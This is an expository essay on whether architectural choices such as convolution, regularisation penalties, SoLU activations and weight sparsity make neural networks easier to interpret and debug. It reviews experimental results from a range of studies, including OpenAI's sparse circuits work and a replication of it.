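The test closest to debugging is to plant a fault in a network and ask people to find it. Their answers are easy to mark because the experimenter knows what the fault is. Some of the networks should have no fault, because otherwise people can do well by reporting a problem every time. However, planted faults may be simpler than natural ones, and experimenters may choose faults that suit their own method.

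### A test that would bear on the whole question

No single measure can establish that a component helps people understand and repair networks, but an experiment could combine several. An experiment on separate modules might go as follows.

1. Train at least ten image networks with separate modules and ten without, on the same data. Match them for loss on both common and rare inputs, and record what each cost to train.
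2. Plant the same fault in all of them, for example by labelling buses as trucks whenever there is snow in the picture. Check that both designs make this error equally often.
3. Before anyone looks inside, write down which part should be responsible, what disabling it should do and what result would count against the prediction. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes similar demands of any claim about debugging, and adds that the part in question must be stable.
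4. Test the predictions with more than one kind of ablation, and compare the results with those for random parts of the same size.
5. Give the networks, along with some that have no fault, to people who don't know what was planted. Everyone gets the same tools and the same amount of time, but only half of them get a description of the design.
6. Score whether they find the fault, and whether their repair works on new pictures without making the network worse at anything else.

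If people repair the modular networks more successfully than the plain ones, and a description of the design increases that advantage, the components have made the learned function easier to understand. If the description makes no difference, that would support Flint's view that components explain the training and not the result. If people repair the plain networks just as well, the tools can find enough structure in them without help from the design.

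## Convolution: what it rules out and what it leaves unexplained

Convolution is the best-studied test case because every convolutional network has a fully connected counterpart that can compute all the same functions and many more. Comparing the two shows how much convolution restricts the functions that training produces, but not whether that restriction makes the trained network easier to interpret.

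### Fitting random labels

If convolution severely narrowed the hypothesis space, a convolutional network would be unable to fit arbitrary labels for thousands of images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They replaced every label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the settings. An image no longer gave any clue to its label, so a network could fit the data only by memorising it.

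The networks did so easily, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. They also fitted images made of random pixels. This table shows results without regularisation for three networks, each with 1.4 to 1.7 million weights.

| Network | Training images, random labels | New images, after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% |
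| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% |

Regularisation mostly didn't prevent memorisation. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95 percent of random labels without regularisation and 91 percent with dropout and weight decay. One exception was AlexNet, which failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay.

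Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can memorise any desired outputs for n different examples of d numbers each. The network uses d weights to turn each example into a single number, its position on a line, and has one unit per example that switches on just before that position. Suppose three examples land at 1, 2 and 3, the units switch on at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Only the first unit is active at 1, so its output weight must be 2. The second weight must then be −6 to bring the total at 2 down to 0, and the third must be 10. For all of CIFAR-10, this method needs about 103,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in Inception.

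These results rule out the explanation that convolutional networks work on new images because they can effectively learn only simple functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, if that were true, random labels would have led to many errors on the training set, and they led to almost none. But convolution must still affect which function a network learns out of the many that fit the training set. Inception and the fully connected network could both memorise the training set, yet when trained on real labels, Inception was 33 points more accurate on new images.

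A convolutional network with a perfect training score may have learned to detect frogs, or it may have memorised the training images and their labels. Inspecting its weights may not show which. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that even when networks are trained on random labels, their weights align with the directions in which the images vary most. Orderly weights can therefore reflect the images alone, without any relation between images and labels.

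### What the design favours before training

A network may be able to fit noise and still fit photographs much faster. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, showed this with convolutional networks that had never seen a collection of images. They gave a network f with random weights θ a fixed random input z, and adjusted the weights to reproduce one damaged picture x₀ by minimising

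‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖².

With enough steps, the network also reproduces the damage, so the method depends on stopping early. In one example, a picture with compression errors looked clean after 2,400 steps, but the errors had returned by 50,000.

One experiment measured how quickly a network fitted four images: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The network fitted the two recognisable images much faster than the other two. Since the shuffled photograph has the same pixel values as the original, the difference in speed between them must come from how the pixels are arranged.

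This preference is strong enough to be useful. On nine standard noisy images, the untrained network scored 31.00 decibels when the team averaged its output over later steps and two runs. A higher score means less error, and a gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error. Two hand-designed denoising methods scored 31.42 and 30.26. When enlarging small pictures fourfold, the untrained network scored 29.90 on one test set, compared with 28.43 for a standard interpolation formula and 32.10 for a network trained on many images.

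Components besides convolution also mattered. Deeper networks filled in missing regions better, while adding connections that skip layers made the results much worse. In *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019), a network that learned how to combine features but kept its spatial filters fixed still fitted a natural image much faster than noise. So the preference for natural images doesn't depend on learning good spatial filters.

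Convolution builds some knowledge of images into a network before training. This helps explain the network's accuracy, but it also means that researchers interpreting the network may mistake an effect of its design for something it learned.

### Removing the constraint during training

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, tested whether a network keeps a convolutional structure when nothing forces it to. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and saved copies along the way. They rewrote each copy as a fully connected network that computed exactly the same function, then continued training with every weight free to change.

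The original convolutional network reached about 72 percent accuracy on new images. A copy rewritten as a fully connected network before any training reached 62.5 percent, while an ordinary fully connected network of the same size reached about 57.5 percent, so starting from a convolutional arrangement helped. Copies rewritten after about 20 passes through the data did better than the original convolutional network. The convolutional constraint seems to matter mainly early in training, when it steers the network towards a good region of the larger hypothesis space.

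To see how far the networks moved from convolution, the team measured

δ = size of the weights outside the local patches / size of all the weights,

where "size" is the square root of the sum of squares. After training, δ was never above 8 percent in the rewritten networks, compared with about 97 percent in the ordinary fully connected one. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because an ordinary network starts with random values everywhere. In a layer that maps one 32 by 32 grid to another, a 3 by 3 patch contains only 9 of every 1,024 weights, so δ would be about 99.6 percent before training. The low figure for the rewritten networks is still informative, because training could have moved them away from local filters and mostly didn't. The team used a smaller step size after rewriting them, which may have limited the movement, but they found a similar pattern with a different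 training algorithm.

The small changes included new long-range weights, some of which formed silhouettes of objects. The network seemed to use these as templates to compare with the whole image. They were useless alone but made the network more accurate when combined with the local filters. Someone who knew how the network had started could have predicted the local filters, but would have had to examine the weights to find the templates.

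### Learning local filters from data

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, separated the effects of local connections and weight sharing by building each network in three versions. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 test images after 4,000 passes through the training data.

| Version | One convolutional layer | Eight convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 87.05% | 89.79% |
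| Local connections, no sharing | 85.86% | 86.07% |
| Fully connected | 78.63% | 63.62% |

Removing weight sharing reduced performance by 1 to 4 points, and removing locality as well reduced it by another 7 to 22. This agrees with the theorem by Poggio and colleagues that the exponential saving comes from local connections. However, the versions differ greatly in size. The deep convolutional network had 1.45 million weights, and its fully connected counterpart had 256 million.

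Neyshabur then tried to get a fully connected network to learn locality. The method, β-LASSO, uses an L1 penalty with strength λ and sets any weight smaller than βλ to zero after each step. It raised the accuracy of the shallow fully connected network from 78.63 to 85.19 percent, close to that of the version with built-in local connections. The first-layer filters became local, although they skipped some pixels within each neighbourhood, perhaps because adjacent pixels contain nearly the same information. Ordinary training of the same network produced filters that covered the whole image.

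The penalty contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, so the locality came from the data. The training data did include altered copies of the images, though, and choosing suitable alterations requires some knowledge of pictures. Neyshabur didn't try to learn weight sharing, arguing that it is useful only if it follows a simple pattern. If any weight could share its value with any other, specifying which weights share a value could take as much information as the sharing saves. Someone examining the resulting network would therefore know roughly which part of the image each unit takes input from, but would still have a different filter to interpret at each position.

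Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, obtained both properties without a special penalty. They trained a two-layer fully connected network with 100 hidden units to distinguish fine patterns from coarser ones in artificial 28-by-28-pixel images of random blobs with sharp edges. The network was right more than 98 percent of the time. About half the hidden units developed local filters, and the other half developed wave-like patterns across the whole image.

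They measured locality with the inverse participation ratio,

IPR(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ wᵢ²)².

The ratio is 1 for a unit with only one nonzero weight, 1/9 for a unit with nine equal weights and the rest zero, and about 0.001 for a unit with all 784 weights equal. During training, the ratio rose for the units with local filters and stayed small for the others.

The local filters had similar shapes at different positions and together covered the image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, they closely resembled the filters that a convolutional network learned from the same data. This is a learned approximation to weight sharing, since nothing forced the filters at different positions to be identical.

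A control experiment showed that correlations between neighbouring pixels were not enough to produce local filters. The team trained a network on blurry images in which each pair of pixels was as correlated as in the originals, but which had no sharp edges. The network was only slightly less accurate, but none of its units developed local filters. Edges show up in statistics that involve more than two pixels at once. When the team removed the four-pixel part of these statistics from the equations for a simplified one-unit network, its filter no longer became local.

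This result supports the view that training can produce structure nobody designed, but Ingrosso and Goldt showed it only on data they constructed for the purpose. They note that fully connected networks trained to classify real images don't develop convolutional structure without additional techniques.

### The same component on different tasks

The value of convolution also depends on the image task. In *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020) rearranged the pixels of every CIFAR-10 training and test image in the same way. This removed the convolutional networks' advantage in recognising objects, while fully connected networks did about as well as before.

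Scrambling had much less effect when the task was to recognise a texture or estimate the average colour. The average colour is (1/N)Σᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the value of pixel i and N is the number of pixels, so one linear unit with equal weights can compute it however the pixels are arranged. The same convolutional design captures something important about object recognition but nothing about average colour.

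Even when convolution suits a task, it can be a poor guide to the cues a network will use. Image classifiers often rely on texture more than shape. Convolution is probably not the main cause, although someone reasoning from the design might well blame its local filters. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either cue, a convolutional network chose the shape 23.2 percent of the time, and a similar network that used attention instead chose it 20.2 percent of the time.

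### One filter for many positions

In every trained network that uses convolution, a filter detects the same thing at every position, apart from effects at the borders. Someone who works out what it detects in one place therefore knows what it detects across the whole image. A 5 by 5 convolution has only 25 weights between two features, few enough to view as a small picture.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used this extensively in *Zoom In* to study InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. One of their main examples is a family of curve-detecting units. When they plotted the 25 weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights formed a curve, surrounded by negative or near-zero weights. The later unit responds when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve at the right places along a longer curve. Early detectors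 for the opposite orientation have negative weights at those places.

Besides studying the weights, the team generated images that activated the units as strongly as possible, examined photographs that activated them, drew artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one detector stopped responding and the next one started. They also checked that later units used the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers set the weights of a network by hand to follow the algorithm they had found. Its units responded to curves of different sizes and orientations much as the originals did. This is strong evidence of understanding, because an important error in the algorithm would probably have made the copy behave differently.

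*Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the same series, studied one of these units. The unit was active in about 11 percent of cases. One author sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly they had activated the unit, and the strongest activations came reliably from curves. Weak activations were much more common and harder to explain. When activations were weighted by strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activated the unit by accident, and they found faint curves in many of the patches labelled as unrelated. They also found that barely visible changes to a curve could greatly alter the unit's response.

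Convolution explains why each detector in InceptionV1 works at every position, but not why the network has curve detectors. The network was trained to name objects, and nothing in its training rewarded it for finding curves. Convolution also doesn't make a filter work at every angle, so the network learned separate detectors for different orientations, whose weights are rotated versions of one another. Researchers discovered this rotational pattern by studying the trained network.

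Deeper in the network, Olah and colleagues found one pathway for dog heads facing left and another for dog heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and later units combine the two to recognise a head facing either way. The same convolutional layers could instead have checked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and the researchers were surprised that the network had learned something more sophisticated.

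Convolution also does nothing to prevent superposition, because it shares weights across positions, while superposition mixes features at the same position. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units each respond to five features, the connection between them represents 25 possible relationships, and looking at its spatial weights won't separate them.

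Even for curves, some orientations seemed to have no detector when researchers looked only at single neurons. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a layer's activity using a few active features at a time, on the early layers of InceptionV1. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps, and they split some polysemantic neurons into clearer features.

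Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but called this evidence anecdotal. All of these networks are convolutional and were trained on natural photographs, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

### When the architecture produces the explanation

An explanation of a convolutional network may look sensible without reflecting what the network learned, because the untrained networks in *Deep Image Prior* already respond to the structure of images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem in saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that matter most for a network's answer. They took a trained Inception network and replaced its weights with random values in 17 stages, working back from the output. If a map explains what the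 network learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced.

Maps from Guided Backprop, a popular method, barely changed even when every weight was random. This method estimates how each pixel affects the output but discards negative values as it works back through the ReLU units. The map of a bird still showed the bird's outline, although the network could no longer recognise birds. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. In maps from two other methods, the bird was still visible but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled, so a person who looked only at the outline could have missed the difference.

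Adebayo and colleagues used a tiny network to show how convolution can produce such pictures. It applies one 3 by 3 filter w to an image x, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up. Away from the borders, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σₖ Σₗ a(i+k, j+l) w(k, l), with k and l each running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 if the unit at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In a uniform part of the image, all nine units are in the same state. If the filter's weights add up to 2, for example, the gradient there is 2 when the units are on and 0 when they are off. Near an edge, some units are on and others off, so the sum includes only some of the weights and usually comes to something else. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

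*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also reports tests on networks trained on random labels until they fitted more than 95 percent of them. For handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit, even though its shape had no relation to the label. Such a map may reveal something about the architecture, but if it looks the same without the learned weights, it can't help anyone find an error in them.

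*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the images. In a picture with one object, both a good explanation and an edge detector will highlight that object. The researchers instead used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those for a random network. Guided Backprop can therefore reflect what a network has learned, but a convincing outline of the only object in a picture is not evidence that it does.

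Other architectures can pass the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a vision transformer designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes to its answer. Randomising the network's weights greatly changed its maps of these contributions, which shows that the maps depend on what the network learned. It doesn't show that people can use them to predict or correct the network's errors.

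### Testing units with people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could work out what single units respond to. They chose 767 units at random from nine image networks and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would score 50 percent.

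With natural photographs as examples, people scored about 80 percent for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 percent. Synthetic images that maximised a unit's activity helped less than photographs in every network where the team tried them. The synthetic images helped more in a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input than in an ordinary version.

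The newest designs in the study, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old. ConvNeXt uses convolution and the transformer relies on attention, so convolution alone didn't make a network's units easier to understand. But the networks also differed in size, training and accuracy, so this wasn't a matched comparison. GoogLeNet may also have had an advantage with the synthetic images, because researchers had developed the technique for making them mainly on that network.

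The scores of about 80 percent come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme photographs, people did much worse. So recognising what activates a unit most is much easier than predicting how it will respond to an ordinary picture, even in a convolutional network, where the same filter applies everywhere.

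## Regularisation and sparse weights

Designers adopted convolution because it suits images, and any gain in interpretability was a side effect. Researchers can use a penalty or constraint to train for interpretability directly, as one of Flint's commenters suggested, if they can measure it at every training step. The usual penalties weren't designed for this, and Zhang and colleagues found that they often don't even stop a network from memorising random labels. The attempts below differ mainly in what they measure.

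### Training a network to behave like a small decision tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, penalised networks whose predictions would take a person many steps to reproduce. To calculate the penalty, they fit a decision tree to the network's own predictions and count how many yes-or-no questions the tree asks about an average example:

Ω(W) = (1/N) Σₙ (questions the tree asks about example n).

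If 80 percent of cases reach a leaf of the tree after two questions and the rest after seven, the penalty is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.

To use gradient descent, the team needed to know how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, and fitting a tree doesn't provide this. They therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the number of questions from the first network's weights, and used the slope of that estimate. Training took less than twice as long as with a squared penalty.

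In one demonstration, a network was trained to classify points in a square as above or below a parabola. Strong L1 and squared penalties simplified the boundary to a straight line, which was inaccurate. The tree penalty produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps that roughly followed the curve and that a small tree could copy.

The team also trained networks to predict what would happen to hospital patients with sepsis. Among networks whose trees averaged 2 to 10 questions per prediction, those trained with the tree penalty were more accurate than those trained with the other penalties. A sepsis specialist found one tree sensible because it predicted the need for a ventilator from measures of breathing. But the tree for deaths in hospital gave high risks to some young patients without organ failure and low risks to others with it. This made the team suspect that the records left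 out something important, a clue that could help someone debug the model.

However, the penalty depends only on the network's predictions, so two networks that make the same predictions receive the same penalty, even if one is far more complicated internally. Flint raised both this objection and the earlier one about cases where the tree and the network disagree, which made up 7 to 19 percent of test cases, depending on the task.

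The approach also requires inputs that mean something to a person. A question such as "Is the patient's breathing rate above 30?" is easy to follow, but a question about the brightness of one pixel explains little. One small tree may also fit a network poorly, so in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) trained the network to resemble a separate small tree in each of several contexts that people define in advance. This may make the trees more accurate, but it still doesn't simplify the network's internal steps.

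### Making single units easier to label

Leavitt and Morcos's experiment with selective neurons, which earlier served as an example of an alternative to ablation, put pressure on the units themselves. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of picture with

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1. Training then minimised

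ordinary loss − α × (average SI),

so that a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α discourages them.

Without this term, the image network ResNet18 correctly classified 51.6 percent of test pictures in a task with small photographs, and its average selectivity was 0.35. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 percent. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25 percent when α was 5.

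The penalty could have rotated the network's activity, moving selectivity from single units to directions across many units rather than removing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective combinations of units. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, so in most of the network the penalty had not just moved the selectivity.

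In a plain-language summary, Facebook AI (2020) compared selective neurons to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. Facebook AI also said that less selective networks handled blur and noise better but were easier to fool with deliberately altered images.

These results are a reason not to force units to match the labels people use, but a unit can be understandable without being class-selective. Curve detectors, for example, are among the best-understood units in any network, but they would have low selectivity scores because they respond to many classes of object. The results therefore don't show that a penalty based on another measure of interpretability would reduce accuracy.

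Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, tried to make neurons in language models easier to interpret by changing the activation function. The new function multiplies each unit's input by its share in a competition with the rest of the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

If four units receive 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so the strongest signal loses little of its strength. If they all receive 2, each outputs only 0.5. A network that spreads one feature over many units therefore loses most of the signal, which creates an incentive during training to concentrate the feature in a single unit. A forum summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, describes the aim as discouraging polysemantic neurons and superposition.

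In blinded tests, people who looked briefly at a neuron found a recognisable concept more often than in ordinary models, and the change had little or no effect on performance. But the researchers found some evidence that the function makes some features easier to see by hiding others more deeply. A count of recognisable neurons doesn't show this, because it leaves out whatever the network stores elsewhere.

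### Keeping one weight in a thousand

A network could be hard to follow even if every neuron stood for one thing, because each neuron in an ordinary layer connects to thousands of others. Leo Gao's forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes activation sparsity, where each feature is active only occasionally, from circuit sparsity, where most features have no connection to most others. Setting most weights to zero guarantees circuit sparsity if one treats the network's neurons and channels as its features.

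Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with sparse weights on Python code in November 2025. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each grid of weights, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. If a grid contained 0.9, −0.7, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05 and the limit was two weights, only 0.9 and −0.7 would remain. A removed weight could return if a single update made it larger than one of the weights that had been kept.

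The researchers began training with all the weights available and gradually reduced the number that could be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

This strictly limits the number of connections, but training still determines which ones to keep. The team also tried a softer method, which penalises an approximate count of the nonzero weights. This method had a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

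Limiting the number of connections discourages superposition. To spread a concept over ten channels, a network needs connections to write to all ten and more connections to read from them. It can use far fewer by keeping the concept in one channel.

The team then used the pruning method described earlier to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model has to predict whether a variable should be followed by `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. A circuit's nodes are very small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and each edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

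The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's at equal loss. They were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, since the model did much worse when the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest intact.

Sparser networks usually had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider network has more places to put each connection, and fewer connections have to share a neuron.

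### How one network closes a string

One sparse model uses a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges to choose the quotation mark that closes a string. The circuit is small enough to follow completely.

1. The model represents the opening mark in channels that later layers can read. It uses different channels for single and double marks.
2. Two neurons in an early layer combine these channels. One is a detector, which is positive for either kind of mark. The other is a classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
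3. Much later, an attention head uses the detector to decide where to look and the classifier to decide what to copy. It finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position.
4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the third step. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose there are ten positions, and the detector gives the opening mark a score of 5 and the others 0. The opening mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94 percent of the attention. If the classifier is +1 there and 0 everywhere else, the head passes on about +0.94, which favours a double mark, while a classifier value of −1 there would give about −0.94, which favours a single one.

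This explanation describes the internal steps, and a person can check it. For example, it assumes that the head's calculation at the last position is always a search for the quotation mark, whatever the text. The simplification is good but not perfect, since replacing that part of the calculation with a constant on all kinds of code raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when the researchers disabled it entirely.

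The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may contribute to other behaviour. Only some of the nodes had the same meaning across all the training text.

A circuit for tracking a variable's type was more complicated. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses that name to find the definition and retrieve the type. The relevant channels have 100 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could work out this circuit without examples of the task. In the harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. Even a partial explanation can help find faults, as a third circuit, which counts brackets, shows.

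To learn how the model closes strings, the researchers still had to find and study the circuit, because knowing that the weights were sparse was not enough. The sparsity constraint left so few connections that they could finish this analysis.

### The price of sparse weights

The 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation applies to running sparse models as well as training them. Graphics chips can't skip scattered zeros without losing speed, because they are fastest when multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for such blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the general-purpose ones can do about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered, a chip must either process blocks made up mostly of zeros or use the slower circuits. Gao and colleagues think that even hardware designed for scattered weights could not match dense hardware,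 because it would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place.

They also had trouble getting past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, whereas a large language model has billions. They conclude that sparse models of this type are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. In the forum post, Gao calls the cost "terrible" and says having to train a special model is a drawback the team accepts to get clean circuits.

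If companies won't use sparse models, studying them has to reveal something about dense ones to be useful. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. One channel in the sparse model represents the type of quotation mark. They gave both models code with a double quotation mark, then set this channel to its value for a single one. After a bridge translated this change into the dense model's activity, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

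These are only two chosen examples, and the team calls the results preliminary. They show that a change people understand in the sparse model can have the expected effect in the dense one, but not that the dense model closes strings by the same steps. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the compute needed, which are extracting sparse circuits from dense models and finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models. It also acknowledges that large parts of even the small sparse models remain unexplained.

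The amount of compute needed also depends on which connections are made sparse. Some researchers make only a network's final layer sparse, which takes much less compute but leaves the other layers unexplained. Others use penalties that encourage units to form clusters without removing most of the weights.

### Small circuits that the network doesn't use

In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the sparse transformer work using models trained on simple English stories. On two tasks that required choosing the right pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On a task about ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The main result mostly held up, and the circuits looked interpretable.

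The researcher then checked whether the circuits matched what the full models did. In the ordinary pronoun task, a model has to complete sentences such as "when Leo laughed," with "he" and "when Rita laughed," with "she". In a nonsense version, the correct answer was "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. No model had learned to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more, but 30 nodes is still very few for a task the models hadn't learned.

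Like the masks that Csordás and colleagues trained, pruning can assemble a circuit that the original network never used. Switching parts off also changes the activity of those that remain. One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. An attention head that attended to the name in the full model attended equally to every word in the pruned circuit, which worked only because the remaining nodes hardly responded to anything except names. The pruned circuit therefore misrepresented how the full model finds the name.

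A third test examined how the circuits generalise. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with the pronoun for the first person, here "her". In all the examples used for pruning, one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The first strategy gives "her" for "when Rita was at the store, Mia urged", and the second gives "him".

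The full model completed 81 percent of such same-gender sentences correctly, so it must mostly have matched the first name. The researcher pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences, which means they used the strategy that the full model mostly didn't use.

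Part of the problem may come from a step that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. Suppose a hundred nodes each push the model slightly towards "her". If pruning removes 95 of them and most other activity, the rescaling amplifies what is left, and the remaining five can look sufficient by themselves. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at its level in the full model, the circuits became much larger. This improved generalisation in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one.

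The replication's author concludes that the results show a flaw in the pruning method but provide little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. The replication also mostly disabled nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The author thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits but required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

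Gao and colleagues also checked their descriptions of the nodes in the string-closing circuit by changing the nodes' activity, so the evidence for that circuit does not come from pruning alone. The ratio of 16 is harder to assess. The same method pruned both the sparse and the dense models, so its flaws may affect both, though not necessarily equally. The ratio could change if researchers accepted only circuits that generalise as the full model does, and the replication's author recommends repeating the comparison this way.

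### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also test sparse models without pruning them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, published in July 2026, does this with the single-weight measure described earlier. The researchers gave a language model the passages where disabling a weight changed the sparse model's predictions most, and the language model wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions. Each function takes a position in the text and returns true if the weight should matter there.

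They scored each description by comparing the model's loss in four conditions. Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. Restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, which recovers 90 percent of the weight's effect. Restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.008, which recovers 20 percent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its best description scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions. The limit on positions excludes the description "always", which would otherwise get a perfect score for every weight.

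According to the study's summary, 12 to 31 percent of the weights in sparse models are interpretable. The detailed results depend on how much unseen text a description has to work on. The strictest test required a reliably high average across ten separate samples.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One unseen sample | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
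| Sparse, simple stories (from the replication) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (from the replication) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they share an architecture. In that comparison, sparse training increased the share of interpretable weights about sixfold on the strictest test. The percentages changed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

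One weight in the Python model mattered only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responded to numbers had nine incoming weights, some of which handled one-digit numbers while others handled two-digit or three-digit ones. Someone who looked only at the neuron's activity would have described it as a number detector and missed this difference between its weights.

The descriptions must also be able to express what the weight responds to. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when its description could mention only the current piece of text, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the description could also mention the eight preceding pieces. Weights that depend on meaning or on distant text may fail because a short function can't describe them, so the true share of weights with a simple description could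 be higher.

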